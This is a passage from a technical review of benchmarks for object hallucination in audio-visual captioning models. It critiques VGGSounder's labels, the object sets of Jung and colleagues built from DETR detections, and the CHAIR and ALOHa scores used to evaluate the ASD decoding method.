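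Over a quarter of VGGSounder's labels are marked audible but not visible, so off-screen sounds are common even in a dataset whose makers tried to exclude them. Only a tiny fraction are marked visible but not audible. Silent objects are common in ordinary video, but the class list consists almost entirely of things that people notice because of their noise.

What counts as a visible barking dog is also unclear. The team's 2026 instructions to Gemini count a label as visible whenever the source is in view, whether or not it can be heard. By that rule, a sleeping dog should be labelled "dog barking" and marked as visible only. An annotator might reasonably decide not to tick that label, and then the dog would not appear in the labels.

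### Correct answers that counted as errors

Zverev and colleagues also scored models with both the old and the new labels, which directly measures how much the missing labels had mattered. They used the hit rate, the share of clips for which at least one of a model's answers is among the correct labels. The Gemini models were given all 309 class names and could choose any number of them.

Adding the human labels raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's hit rate on audio-visual labels by 27.63 points, while the automatically added synonyms and general classes raised it by only 2.10. Its final hit rate was 75.4%, so with the original labels it must have been around 46%. The model was therefore marked wrong on about 54% of the clips under the original labels, and in about half of those it had named something that people could confirm.

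This figure may be too high, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the models that proposed labels for the workers to check, so its correct answers were more likely to end up in the new ground truth than those of other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash proposed no labels and gained only 11.13 points. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did propose labels, gained 16.36, and VideoLLaMA 2, which did not, gained about 28 in the revised results of 2026. The gain evidently also depends on other differences between the models. Even the smallest of these gains is larger than many of the differences researchers report between models.

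The point about labels doesn't depend on these models' scores, which no longer matter much because the models are long superseded. True answers that were missing from VGGSound's labels in 2020 are still missing for anyone who uses those labels today, and better models will name more of them.

However, the hit rate shows only that errors had been overcounted, not how many remain. One correct answer is enough for a hit, so a model that names a man, a violin and an imaginary dog scores the same as one that names only the man and the violin.

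The scoring for open models was even less sensitive to invented content. These models handled a list of 309 names poorly, so the researchers asked them for a short description and gave it to a model judge, Qwen3, along with the correct labels. The judge decided only whether the description matched each correct label and did not check anything else in it. The judge was also lenient about instruments. In an example from its instructions, a description of a man playing a "regular piano" counts as a match for "playing hammond organ", with a score of 3 out of 5. As published, VGGSounder tests whether models find what is there, so counting what they invent requires a different score on the same labels.

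### Modality confusion

One of VGGSounder's own scores does come close to the subject of cross-modal hallucination. The modality confusion score, written μ, counts clips that a model gets right from one channel and wrong when it receives both:

μ_M = 100 × (clips in M answered correctly from one channel but wrongly from both) / (all clips)

M is the group of clips under test. For μ_A, the clips have audible labels and the single channel is the sound, while for μ_V, they have visible labels and the single channel is the picture. A third version, μ_A∩V, counts clips that a model classifies correctly from either channel alone but not from both together. "Correct" means a hit, as above.

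Five of the seven general-purpose models had a higher μ_A than μ_V, meaning they lost more correct answers about the sound when the picture was added than about the picture when the sound was added. This agrees with the experiments of Selvakumar and colleagues, in which the picture interfered with what models reported about the sound.

μ_A is easy to misread because it is a percentage of all clips, so a model that recognizes little from sound alone has few correct answers to lose. If a model is right on 400 of 1,000 clips from sound alone and loses 100 of them when the picture is added, its μ_A is 10. If another is right on 40 and loses 30, its μ_A is only 3, although it has lost three quarters of its correct answers. The last column of the table roughly corrects for this by dividing μ_A by the hit rate from sound alone.

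| Model | Hit rate, sound only | μ_A | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 33% | 14.4 | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35% | 3.1 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19% | 2.6 | 14% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 59% | 14.3 | 24% |
| Ola | 59% | 17.1 | 29% |

Ola has the highest μ_A, but Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the largest share of its correct answers. Some of these losses might have occurred without any interference, since a language model can answer differently when given the same clip twice. Zverev and colleagues do not report how often this happens. The score also leaves out the clips where the second channel helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a much higher hit rate with both channels (59%) than with sound alone, though the two rates cover different sets of labels.

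More importantly, μ measures lost correct answers rather than invented objects. In the example of the zebra whose braying led a model to add a dog to its caption, the model names the zebra from the picture alone, which is a hit. With the sound it names the zebra and the dog, which is still a hit, so μ does not register the error. If the model had instead dropped the zebra and named nothing, μ would have counted a case without any hallucination.

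### Other datasets that could serve

Several older datasets have the kind of labels that VGGSound lacks, mostly for far fewer classes. *Adapting to the Unknown* (2025) uses two of them, AVE and LLP. AVE has 4,143 clips and labels only events that are both visible and audible, so it leaves out off-screen sounds. LLP (Look, Listen, and Parse) has 11,849 ten-second clips in 25 classes.

*Unified Multisensory Perception* (2020) introduced LLP and describes second-by-second labels for 1,849 of its clips, with audible and visible events labelled separately. The other 10,000 clips have one list each, which *Improving Audio-Visual Video Parsing with Pseudo Visual Labels* (2023) describes as the union of the audible and visible events. The union could be used for the presence rule, and the separate labels for the channel rule. Zverev and colleagues leave LLP out of their comparison of datasets.

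They do include Perception Test and Epic-Sounds, and list both as having several labels per clip and separate annotations for audio and video. Epic-Sounds covers only first-person video. *Teacher-Guided Pseudo Supervision and Cross-Modal Alignment for Audio-Visual Video Parsing* (2025) uses UnAV-100 alongside LLP. UnAV-100 has over 30,000 labelled events, but like AVE, it is for locating events that are both seen and heard.

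| Dataset | Clips or videos | Classes | Several labels | Separate labels for sound and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound | about 200,000 | 309 | no | no |
| VGGSounder | 15,446 | 309 | yes | yes |
| AudioSet | 2.1 million | 527 | yes | no, sound only |
| UnAV-100 | 10,790 | 100 | yes | no |
| Epic-Sounds | about 700 | 44 | yes | yes |
| AVE | 4,143 | 28 | yes | no |
| LLP | 11,849 | 25 | yes | for 1,849 clips |
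| Perception Test | about 11,600 | 16 | yes | yes |

With LLP's 25 classes, checking every class in both channels takes 50 decisions per clip, fewer than the 60 or so that VGGSounder's workers made on their shortened lists, so labels for LLP could be about as complete as MS-COCO's. But a CHAIR-style program that recognizes only 25 kinds of event would ignore most of what a modern model writes, including most of its hallucinations. With 309 classes it would recognize far more, but nobody can check every class, so the ground truth depends on which candidate labels models and search engines happened to produce.

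VGGSounder is the best compromise of these for sounds because it has the widest range of classes with channel marks and a test set large enough to compare models. It would still be a poor list of what is in the picture. An annotator labelling a clip of a street musician can record the guitar, the singing and the traffic, but has no class for the bench the musician is sitting on. The labels therefore can't show whether a bench mentioned in a caption is real or invented.

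## Building object sets from VGGSound and AudioSet labels

VGGSounder has no class for the street musician's bench, but benches are among MS-COCO's 80 categories, so an object detector, a program that finds and names things in an image, can add the bench to the clip's object list. Jung and colleagues built their benchmark this way, taking the source of the sound from the dataset's labels and the visible background objects from a detector. A caption may name anything from the labels or the detector.

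The researchers found no established benchmark for hallucination in audio-visual captions, so they built a substitute to test their own method, which tries to reduce hallucinations by shifting a model's attention between groups of sink tokens. They describe the benchmark in less than a page of an appendix. They assume that VGGSound and AudioSet label sounds reliably but leave out much of the visual background. The visual labels are clearly incomplete, but the datasets also leave some sounds unlabeled, and a detector that processes only video frames can't add those.

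### Three sets of clips

| Set | Clips | Which clips qualify | Labels per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound-Animal | 363 | one animal, seen and heard, no birds | one |
| VGGSound-All | about 1,200 | VGGSound and VGGSounder agree, up to 10 clips per object class | one or more |
| AudioSet | about 680 | one clear sound source, seen and heard | one |

Jung and colleagues made the animal set because they found that models hallucinate most often in clips of animals. The set is meant to be hard, so hallucination rates measured on it are a poor guide to rates on ordinary video. They left out birds, whose classes overlap too much, and dropped clips where VGGSounder's labels contradict the original VGGSound label. They kept a remaining clip only if VGGSounder labels the animal as both visible and audible and lists no other class.

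Taken literally, the last condition would exclude every clip of a barking dog, because VGGSounder always gives such clips a second label, the synonym "dog bow-wow". The researchers presumably treated synonyms as one class, but the paper doesn't say so.

VGGSound-All is broader and keeps clips with several labels, counting every label as true. "Agreement" here probably means that VGGSounder's annotators confirmed the original label, since VGGSound has only one label per clip and the two lists can't be identical. The paper's main text gives the size as about 1,000 clips, while the appendix gives about 1,200. The published percentages for Qwen2.5-Omni mostly fit a set of 1,192, so the appendix is probably right.

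Both VGGSound sets depend on the version of VGGSounder used. Jung and colleagues published in May 2026, a month before the revised labels came out, so anyone who rebuilds the sets from the current labels will get somewhat different clips. A clip that had two labels in May may now have one and qualify for the animal set, while another may have lost the label that qualified it.

### How the AudioSet clips were cleaned

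For AudioSet, the researchers reused a subset that Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) had prepared for MMA-Bench, the benchmark in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*. MMA-Bench tests whether a model can answer a question about the picture when the sound contradicts it, and the reverse. Chen, Chakka and colleagues needed clips with a single, unmistakable source, so they filtered AudioSet's evaluation split, which has 20,371 clips and 527 classes, in four stages.

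1. Classes. They merged very specific classes into broader ones and removed classes that have no visible action, such as "Alarm", or an ambiguous meaning. This left 61 classes.

2. Labels. They kept only the most specific label on each branch of AudioSet's class hierarchy. They then discarded clips with labels from unrelated branches, such as a vehicle and an animal, and clips with any label from a removed class. After this stage 3,518 clips remained, each with one label.

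3. Automatic check. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered four yes/no questions about each clip. It had to say whether the labelled thing was clearly visible with the sound removed, whether it was clearly audible with the frames blacked out, and then both again with picture and sound together. Only clips with four yeses stayed, which left 1,102.

4. Human check. Two researchers watched each remaining clip, and both had to accept it. The source had to be the main thing in the frame and be moving, and its sound had to dominate. They rejected clips with loud background music or, unless the class was a kind of speech, intelligible talking. The final set has 658 clips in 49 classes.

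Jung and colleagues report about 680 clips in the subset and do not explain the difference of about two dozen.

The automatic check is awkward because it relies on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, one of the two main models that Jung and colleagues test. The check removed any clip in which Qwen failed to recognize an object by sight or by ear, so the set is probably missing many clips where Qwen would have misidentified an animal's sound and hallucinated another animal. The other model, video-SALMONN-o1, did not influence the selection in this way.

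The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because a yes from this model is weak evidence that it recognized the sound. When Chen and colleagues gave it a list of class names and asked which best described the sound, it chose correctly for only 46.6% of the final clips, although it had earlier marked the right sound as clearly audible in all of them. The two human checkers also rejected 444 of the 1,102 clips that it had passed.

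### From labels to objects

A label such as "dog barking" has to become an object, here a dog. Jung and colleagues extended CHAIR's vocabulary and synonym lists to match each dataset's classes. This is straightforward for classes that name an animal or a machine.

The paper doesn't explain how it handles classes that name an action. "Playing volleyball" could add a ball to the object set, the players, or both. If it adds nothing and the ball moves too fast for the detector to find, the caption "Two women play volleyball" is scored as hallucinating a ball, provided the synonym list maps "volleyball" to "ball". If the class does add a ball, the same caption is scored as correct.

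The researchers may have avoided part of the problem by leaving such classes out. They sampled clips for each "object class", and ten clips from each of the 309 classes would have given 3,090 clips rather than about 1,200. But many classes may have had fewer than ten clips that qualified.

To find background objects, they cut every clip to at most ten seconds, took ten evenly spaced frames and ran DETR on them. For a ten-second clip, that is about one frame per second, which is enough to catch a dog that runs through the picture near the end. DETR, which Facebook's AI researchers introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), draws a box around each object it detects and gives it a category and a confidence score. The ground-truth object set combines these detections with the labels.

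The paper doesn't state which trained version of DETR the researchers used, but it was most likely trained on MS-COCO. The DETR paper they cite reports results on MS-COCO, and for the object sets they say they followed Petryk and colleagues, who used a version "fine-tuned on MS COCO". A detector trained on MS-COCO would recognize the same 80 categories as the original CHAIR, and the visual background would again consist of people, couches, benches and so on, without lamps or rugs. The paper also doesn't give the confidence threshold. This setting affects the hallucination rate, because a lower threshold lets more false objects into the set and a higher one leaves more real objects out.

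Jung and colleagues also report ALOHa, which compares objects by meaning and has no fixed vocabulary. They say its reference objects come from reference captions, but neither VGGSound nor AudioSet includes captions, so they presumably used the merged object set. The detector would then have a much harder job than in the original ALOHa, where it only supplemented human captions. On 400 captions that experts had checked for hallucinations, Petryk and colleagues found that ALOHa located the hallucinated object in 20.3% of the faulty captions with DETR's detections and in 19.6% without them. ALOHa therefore relied almost entirely on the human captions, which the repurposed sets lack.

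### Scoring a barking dog

Suppose a clip has the label "dog barking" and DETR detects a person and a couch, so the ground-truth object set is dog, person and couch. A model writes: "A dog barks at a man on a couch while a cat meows and a clock ticks." The clip has no cat, but it does have a clock ticking off screen, which is missing from the labels.

| Mention | In the clip | Source in the object set | Verdict |
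|---|---|---|---|
| dog | seen and heard | label | correct |
| man | seen | DETR | correct |
| couch | seen | DETR | correct |
| cat | absent | none | hallucinated |
| clock | heard only | none | hallucinated |

Two of the five mentions count as hallucinated, so C_I is 40%. It should be 20%, because the model was right about the clock. C_S doesn't change, since the caption counts as hallucinated anyway because of the cat. If the model had left out the cat, the caption would have been wrongly counted as hallucinated because of the clock.

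Suppose instead that a cat is asleep on the couch and DETR detects it. The merged set becomes dog, person, couch and cat, and C_I falls to 20%. The one remaining "hallucination" is the clock, which is real but missing from the set. The caption's only false claim is the meow, which counts as correct because the visible cat is in the set. Under the channel rule, which checks claims about sight and sound separately, the true figure is also 20%, but the error is the meow rather than the clock.

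Merging the visual and audio label lists removes the record of whether a label such as "cat" came from the picture or the soundtrack, so an evaluator using only the merged set can't detect errors that depend on that difference.

### What the detector misses and what it invents

Unlike MS-COCO's photographs, the repurposed clips have no human labels for the visible background and no reference captions to fill the gaps. The appendix doesn't mention anyone checking the finished object sets.

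DETR is weakest on small objects, as *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* acknowledges. *Deformable DETR* (2020), which improves on it, reports the original's average precision on MS-COCO as 61.1 for large objects and 20.5 for small ones. Average precision also penalizes false detections and badly placed boxes, so these figures are not the shares of objects found, and box position doesn't matter here. Still, DETR is much more likely to miss a phone in somebody's hand or a clock on the far wall than a couch.

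Objects are harder to identify in video because motion can blur the frames and many clips have low resolution. Chen and colleagues found that 320 × 240 pixels was a common size among the AudioSet clips they used for training. A cup in the background of such a frame may be only a few pixels wide. A language model given the whole scene might still name the cup correctly, if only because it is next to a coffee machine.

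When DETR misses an object, a correct mention of it can be counted as a hallucination, just as when an MS-COCO label is missing. Jung and colleagues don't report how often DETR misses objects in these clips. Using ten frames helps when an object is briefly hidden or out of shot, but much less when it is small in all ten.

Ten frames also give the detector ten chances to detect something that isn't there. These false detections have the opposite effect of hiding hallucinations, because a model isn't penalized for naming an object that DETR wrongly added to the set. A random false detection does little harm, since the model is unlikely to name the same absent object. Shared errors matter more, and there will be some because both the detector and the model are likely to confuse things that look alike.

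Detectors can mislabel animals they were not trained on. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) reports that Faster R-CNN, an older detector not trained on sheep, labelled them as cows and a horse with confidences of 90% to 98%. MS-COCO has only ten kinds of animal, and VGGSound has more, including donkeys. If DETR takes a donkey for a horse, the object set contains both, and a model that describes "a donkey braying at a horse" gets a perfect score for a clip with one animal in it, even though the animal set is supposed to catch this kind of error.

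A newer detector wouldn't necessarily solve this. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) tests detectors on background objects from 50 categories outside MS-COCO. It shows confident false detections from YOLOv9-E and RTMDet-X, both much newer than DETR, and from Grounding DINO, which can look for any object a user names.

With the extended vocabulary, CHAIR recognizes words from both MS-COCO and the dataset's own classes, but a detector trained on MS-COCO can check only for the 80 MS-COCO categories. The table shows what can add a real object to the set, depending on which vocabulary contains its name.

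| Vocabulary | Example | Seen but silent | Heard but not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO only | couch | DETR | nothing |
| MS-COCO and the dataset | dog | DETR | label |
| Dataset only | guitar | usually nothing | label |
| Neither | lamp | CHAIR ignores the word | CHAIR ignores the word |

Suppose a caption correctly mentions a guitar leaning against a wall. The original CHAIR ignores the word "guitar". The extended version counts it as a hallucination, because DETR can't detect guitars and the annotators had only classes such as "playing acoustic guitar", which doesn't fit an instrument that nobody is playing.

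A detector like Grounding DINO could also look for the added classes, with the risk of false detections just described. For missing sounds, Jung and colleagues could have used a sound-event detection model, which marks when a given sound occurs in a soundtrack. They use one elsewhere in the same paper to find the audio tokens that belong to an object, but not to complete the object sets. It might have found the clock, though it would also make mistakes.

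### What clean clips leave out

Choosing clips with one clear source partly remedies incomplete labels. Annotators have less to overlook in a clip of a dog barking in a quiet room than in one of a street market. Single-source clips are therefore safer for a score that treats every unlabelled object as absent, since that score would count a correct mention of an overlooked object as a hallucination.

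The drawback is that the cleaned clips lack much of what makes sound difficult. *Attribution-Guided Shared-Private Decoupling for Noise-Reduced Audio-Visual Representation Learning* (2026) reports that unfiltered AudioSet contains sounds with off-screen sources, silent parts of the picture, and background audio unrelated to the scene. The cleaning deliberately removes most of these, and only about 3% of the evaluation clips remain.

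Zverev and colleagues argue against dropping clips whose sound and picture don't match, as other teams had done, because inaudible and invisible things are common in natural video and a benchmark should include them. They added channel marks to VGGSounder so that users could study such clips. Jung and colleagues use the marks to filter those clips out of the animal set. VGGSound-All has no stated requirement that every label be both visible and audible, so it probably keeps some off-screen sounds, but there are no separate scores for them.

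MMA-Bench gives an idea of how much this matters. For each of the 658 clean clips, Chen and colleagues made a copy with a soundtrack from a different class, such as a video of a church bell with the sound of a barking dog. They then asked models which class best described the picture and which best described the sound. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Model | Picture, clean clip | Picture, swapped sound | Sound, clean clip | Sound, swapped sound |
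|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |

All three models lost at least 20 points on the sound. Part of their accuracy on clean clips must come from the picture. With the soundtrack replaced by silence, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still named the removed sound correctly in 54.4% of cases, more often than when the sound was present. These results come from multiple-choice answers rather than captions, and the models are no longer the newest. But the results agree with the caption experiments of Selvakumar and colleagues, where descriptions of sound became much worse after a swap.

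Jung and colleagues describe their AudioSet clips as clean, so they appear to have used only the unaltered half of the benchmark. The swapped half would have suited a test of cross-modal hallucination, since the classes of the picture and the sound are both known. If a clip shows a church bell but plays barking, a caption that describes the bell ringing is wrong about the sound, yet it would pass a check against a merged set of "bell" and "dog". Catching that error would have required separate lists for visible and audible objects.

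Using clean clips removes conflicts where the audio and video contain different things, but not those where the model misinterprets one of them. In one clean clip, a zebra brayed in full view, but the model still identified the sound as a dog.

### The case for the merged set

Building the object sets takes little work. Running DETR on ten frames from each of about 2,200 clips means processing some 22,000 images, a small job for a single graphics card, and people had already checked the labels for other projects. Writing new descriptions of sound is slow by comparison. Selvakumar and colleagues note that video captions are abundant, while human captions of sound are expensive and hard to find.

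The method is also repeatable, at least for anyone who has the list of clips and the detector's settings, since DETR's weights don't change. Unlike the hand labels of Nishimura and colleagues, the object sets are tied to the clips, so they can also be used to check captions from later models.

C_S and C_I use the same formulas as in the image benchmark, so researchers can carry over existing methods. Jung and colleagues adapted two methods for reducing hallucination in image captions to video with sound, and compared them with their own on these scores. Scores for video are not directly comparable with those for photographs, because a model's worse score on video than on MS-COCO may be due to the model, the harder material or the detector.

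The design works reasonably well for the error the researchers had in mind. In the zebra example, the label adds the zebra to the object set, and DETR probably does too. DETR can also detect dogs, which are often large in the frame, so it would probably have found one if it were there. The set contains no dog, so the caption's dog correctly counts as a hallucination. The method is most reliable when the invented object is one of MS-COCO's ten animals and the clip contains only one animal of a kind that DETR can detect. It is less reliable when the caption mentions background objects, such as things on a shelf.

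### Using the channel marks

VGGSounder contains most of what a stricter version would need. That version could use two sets for each clip instead of one merged set. The visible set would contain the labels marked visible and DETR's detections, and the audible set would contain the labels marked audible. Claims about what is seen would be checked against the visible set, and claims about what is heard against the audible set. A vague phrase such as "there is a dog nearby" could match either set.

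In the clip with the sleeping cat, the visible set is dog, person, couch and cat, and the audible set is dog. A caption that mentions a meow now counts as an error. The unlabelled clock is still a false alarm, because separating the lists doesn't add missing objects to them.

This would take almost no work for the animal set. Every clip there has one annotated source, which is seen and heard, so the audible set contains only that animal. If DETR finds a second animal and the caption says it makes a sound, that claim is counted as wrong. The cleaned AudioSet clips, which don't come from VGGSounder, would work the same way because the checks had already established that the labelled source is visible and audible. The only new step is to decide which phrases in a caption are about sound, and a language model could do that for most sentences.

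The marks would also let a benchmark keep the difficult clips. It could put clips with off-screen sounds in a separate group and report how often models describe the source as visible. VGGSounder has so few labels for silent visible objects that a group for them would have to rely on DETR, and therefore on MS-COCO's categories.

The accuracy of an audible set depends on the annotators' hearing. VGGSounder's raw answers could be more useful here than its final labels because they also include the proposed classes that workers rejected. If workers rejected "cat meowing", that is direct evidence against a meow in a caption, whereas its absence from the labels is much weaker evidence if nobody proposed it. A score built on the raw answers could count as hallucinations only the sounds that people had listened for and not heard, and leave the ticking clock undecided.

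## What the repurposed sets measured and how far the numbers hold

Jung and colleagues scored captions from two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-Omni and video-SALMONN-o1. In their printed examples, they instruct the model to describe what it sees and hears "in a single sentence", so the captions are short, like those in the first CHAIR experiments of 2018. The table gives each score for the unmodified model and then with ASD, their method for reducing hallucination. Lower is better for C_S and C_I, and higher for F1 and ALOHa.

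| Set | Model | C_S | C_I | F1 | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound-Animal | Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.21 → 36.91 | 37.13 → 34.15 | 55.24 → 52.44 | 40.71 → 42.77 |
| VGGSound-Animal | video-SALMONN-o1 | 37.74 → 25.07 | 32.09 → 25.71 | 53.68 → 50.89 | 36.21 → 43.29 |
| VGGSound-All | Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.70 → 29.65 | 20.67 → 21.74 | 58.69 → 55.81 | 35.02 → 38.89 |
| VGGSound-All | video-SALMONN-o1 | 30.63 → 21.11 | 22.39 → 18.42 | 53.40 → 50.10 | 32.74 → 36.63 |
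| AudioSet | Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.92 → 8.54 | 10.93 → 10.20 | 69.73 → 72.98 | 38.24 → 38.32 |
| AudioSet | video-SALMONN-o1 | 11.39 → 6.57 | 14.91 → 9.50 | 67.27 → 67.29 | 36.81 → 39.64 |

By these figures, unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni names an absent object in almost half of its captions of animal clips but fewer than one in eleven of its captions of AudioSet clips. ASD lowers C_S in all six comparisons, by a third in some and by almost nothing in one.

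Adaptive Sink-Guided Decoding (ASD) needs no retraining because it only changes how the model chooses each word. The model runs twice for every word, once normally and once with its attention shifted from sink tokens tied to a single channel to those that hold joint information about sound and picture. ASD then blends the two sets of word probabilities. It gives the second run more weight when the first attends heavily to single-channel sink tokens, and no weight when those tokens' share of attention is below a threshold. With ASD, the model takes 3.7 times as long per token.

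### How many captions changed

The animal set has 363 clips, so a rate of 48.21% is 175 captions. The 95% margin for sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way. The margins for Qwen2.5-Omni are about 2.6 points on VGGSound-All and 2.1 on AudioSet.

The difference between two runs has a wider margin of error than either run alone. On the animal set, that margin is about 7 points if the runs are treated as unrelated samples. ASD lowered C_S there by 11.3 points, from 175 captions to 134, which is very unlikely to be chance. On VGGSound-All, the improvement is only 1 point, or about a dozen captions out of 1,200, which is within the margin of error of almost 4 points.

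On AudioSet, the published rates for unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni fit 61 faulty captions out of 684. The rate with ASD, 8.54%, fits 58 out of 679 but no whole number out of 684. If these counts are right, the run with ASD produced three fewer faulty captions and is missing five clips.

Both runs used the same clips, which normally makes a comparison more precise, but only if we know how many captions improved and how many got worse. The paper gives only the totals. For AudioSet, those counts would hardly matter. Even if only three captions had changed and all three had improved, three changes that were each equally likely to be better or worse would all go the same way one time in four.

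ASD did much better with video-SALMONN-o1. Its C_S fell by 12.7, 9.5 and 4.8 points on the three sets, and each drop is larger than its margin. With the smaller, three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, C_S fell from 51.24% to 43.25% on animals, just beyond the margin. The drops on the other two sets, from 40.52% to 37.25% and from 16.23% to 15.50%, were within the margin. For both sizes of Qwen, then, the drop in C_S is clear only on animal clips.

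A reverse test of ASD raised attention to the single-channel sink tokens and lowered it for the joint ones, which should cause more hallucinations if the explanation behind ASD is right. Hallucinations did increase on VGGSound-All, with C_S rising to 33.39% and C_I to 24.50%. The result was mixed on the animal set, where C_I rose from 37.13% to 41.74% but C_S fell slightly, to 46.83%. On AudioSet, so few errors remain that ASD and its reverse are hard to tell apart. The reversed method gave a C_S of 9.65%, eight captions more than ASD, and both versions raised F1 above that of the unmodified model.

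These margins of error reflect only which clips were sampled. When an object is missing from the ground-truth set, a caption that correctly names it is counted as hallucinating, and a larger sample doesn't reduce this error. These false alarms affect a comparison less when two methods name the same number of objects, because both then get about as many. A method that names fewer objects gets fewer false alarms as well as fewer real hallucinations.

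### Fewer inventions or fewer objects

On VGGSound-All, ASD improved Qwen2.5-Omni's C_S but worsened its C_I. This can happen if the model names fewer objects and many of those it drops were correct.

The published scores make it possible to check. F1 normally combines precision P, the share of mentions that are correct, with recall R, the share of true objects that the captions mention:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

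If precision P is 1 − C_I, then recall R = F1 × P / (2P − F1). For Qwen2.5-Omni on the animal set, P rises from 62.9% to 65.9%, and the implied recall falls from about 49% to 44%. Because the true objects are the same in both runs, the number of correct mentions should change in proportion to recall, and the number of false mentions follows from C_I. The table gives these estimates for all six comparisons. They are approximate because Jung and colleagues don't state their F1 formula and repeated mentions of an object would distort the estimate.

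| Set | Model | Implied recall | Correct mentions | False mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound-Animal | Qwen2.5-Omni | 49% → 44% | −12% | −22% |
| VGGSound-Animal | video-SALMONN-o1 | 44% → 39% | −13% | −36% |
| VGGSound-All | Qwen2.5-Omni | 47% → 43% | −7% | −1% |
| VGGSound-All | video-SALMONN-o1 | 41% → 36% | −11% | −30% |
| AudioSet | Qwen2.5-Omni | 57% → 61% | +7% | −1% |
| AudioSet | video-SALMONN-o1 | 56% → 54% | −4% | −42% |

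If a model dropped mentions at random, correct and false ones would fall by the same percentage. For video-SALMONN-o1, false mentions fell by a far larger percentage than correct ones on every set, so ASD did more than shorten the captions at random. The result is less favourable for Qwen2.5-Omni on animals. Total mentions fell by about 16%, which alone would account for roughly two thirds of the drop in false ones. On VGGSound-All, the same model lost correct mentions and kept nearly all of its false ones.

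Dropping mentions at random is also too easy a comparison. Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, so a model that stopped earlier would lose more false mentions than correct ones. In all four of the paper's examples, the unmodified model describes the visible animal and then adds one or two absent ones in the last clause, such as a pig that "oinks in the background" of a clip of a lion. The captions produced with ASD omit these added animals. Scoring only the first clause of each unmodified caption would be a useful control, but the paper reports no such test.

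This habit does almost no harm in the animal set, because every clip has a single annotated source and a second animal is nearly always wrong. VGGSound-All includes clips with several labels, where a second clause may well describe something real. That could be why C_I got worse on that set.

In one of the examples, an error also stays in the caption but CHAIR stops counting it. The unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni describes a donkey by a fence while a pig oinks loudly. With ASD, the model instead describes the donkey making "a variety of funny noises, including oinking, screaming, and burping". The researchers correctly present this caption as free of hallucinated objects, and removing the pig is an improvement, but the model still seems to have mistaken the bray for an oink. In another example, ASD removes a dog and a cat from the caption for a clip of a ferret. The new caption describes the ferret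 only as "making a lot of noise", which is probably correct but so vague that it could hardly be wrong.

### CHAIR and ALOHa disagree

Jung and colleagues compared ASD with four other methods that need no retraining. Two of them, PAI and VCD, come from work on images. PAI increases attention to all the audio and video tokens. VCD runs the model a second time on noisy versions of the sound and picture and lowers the scores of words that are still likely, since those words probably come from the model's language habits.

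The other two were designed for models that take in sound. *AVCD* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2025) adapts the idea behind VCD. It identifies which of text, picture or sound dominates the model's attention, masks the most attended tokens in the other two, and contrasts the result with the normal output. *Fork-Merge Decoding* (FMD) processes sound and picture separately in the model's early layers and merges them later. Each paper shares two authors with the study that tested the methods here, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain poor results.

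The table shows C_S and ALOHa for Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Method | Animal, C_S | Animal, ALOHa | All, C_S | All, ALOHa | AudioSet, C_S | AudioSet, ALOHa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.2 | 40.7 | 30.7 | 35.0 | 8.9 | 38.2 |
| PAI | 51.2 | 39.5 | 32.2 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 36.9 |
| VCD | 51.5 | 40.3 | 32.6 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 37.0 |
| AVCD | 51.5 | 38.5 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 10.8 | 59.3 |
| FMD | 50.9 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 32.5 | 13.6 | 63.7 |

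On the animal set, all four methods have a higher C_S than the unmodified model, but only by 10 to 12 captions. This difference is too small to show that any of them makes hallucination worse, or to rank them against one another. None of them comes close to ASD's 36.9%. PAI and VCD changed video-SALMONN-o1's C_S by at most 2.5 points on any set, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

The ALOHa scores on AudioSet are hard to believe, and they conflict with the CHAIR results. AVCD scores 59.3 and FMD 63.7 on ALOHa, while the unmodified model and ASD both score about 38, which would make AVCD and FMD by far the best methods on that set. Under CHAIR, however, both do worse than the unmodified model, which has 61 faulty captions compared with about 74 for AVCD and about 93 for FMD. The difference between FMD and the unmodified model is larger than sampling error would explain.

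Jung and colleagues correctly state that ASD has the highest ALOHa on the two VGGSound sets, but they don't comment on AudioSet. Their other eight ALOHa scores on AudioSet, from two models and four settings, all lie between 32.5 and 39.6. On the VGGSound sets, AVCD and FMD score slightly below the unmodified model. Only these two methods jump by more than 20 points on AudioSet, which looks more like the result of a different reference list or a mistake in the table than a property of the captions.

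CHAIR and ALOHa also disagree on results that have no apparent errors. On AudioSet, VCD improved video-SALMONN-o1's CHAIR scores, lowering C_S from 11.39% to 9.34% and C_I from 14.91% to 12.52%, but the model's ALOHa score worsened, falling from 36.8 to 32.5.

On AudioSet, CHAIR finds no hallucination in 91% of unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni's captions, yet their average ALOHa score is only 38 out of 100. ALOHa scores a caption by how similar its worst-matching object is to the reference, so the low average suggests that most captions contain something that matches the references poorly. The likely cause is that ALOHa considers every object a caption names, while the references contain only the labels and whatever the detector found. When a caption says that a ferret plays on a carpet, CHAIR ignores "carpet" unless someone has added it to the vocabulary. ALOHa has to pair the carpet with a reference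 object, and it will find no good match even if the carpet is there. With these references, ALOHa probably measures how many unlisted things a caption mentions at least as much as how many it invents. CHAIR is the more credible of the two on these sets, though nobody has checked either against human judgements of the same captions.

### Tests by other groups

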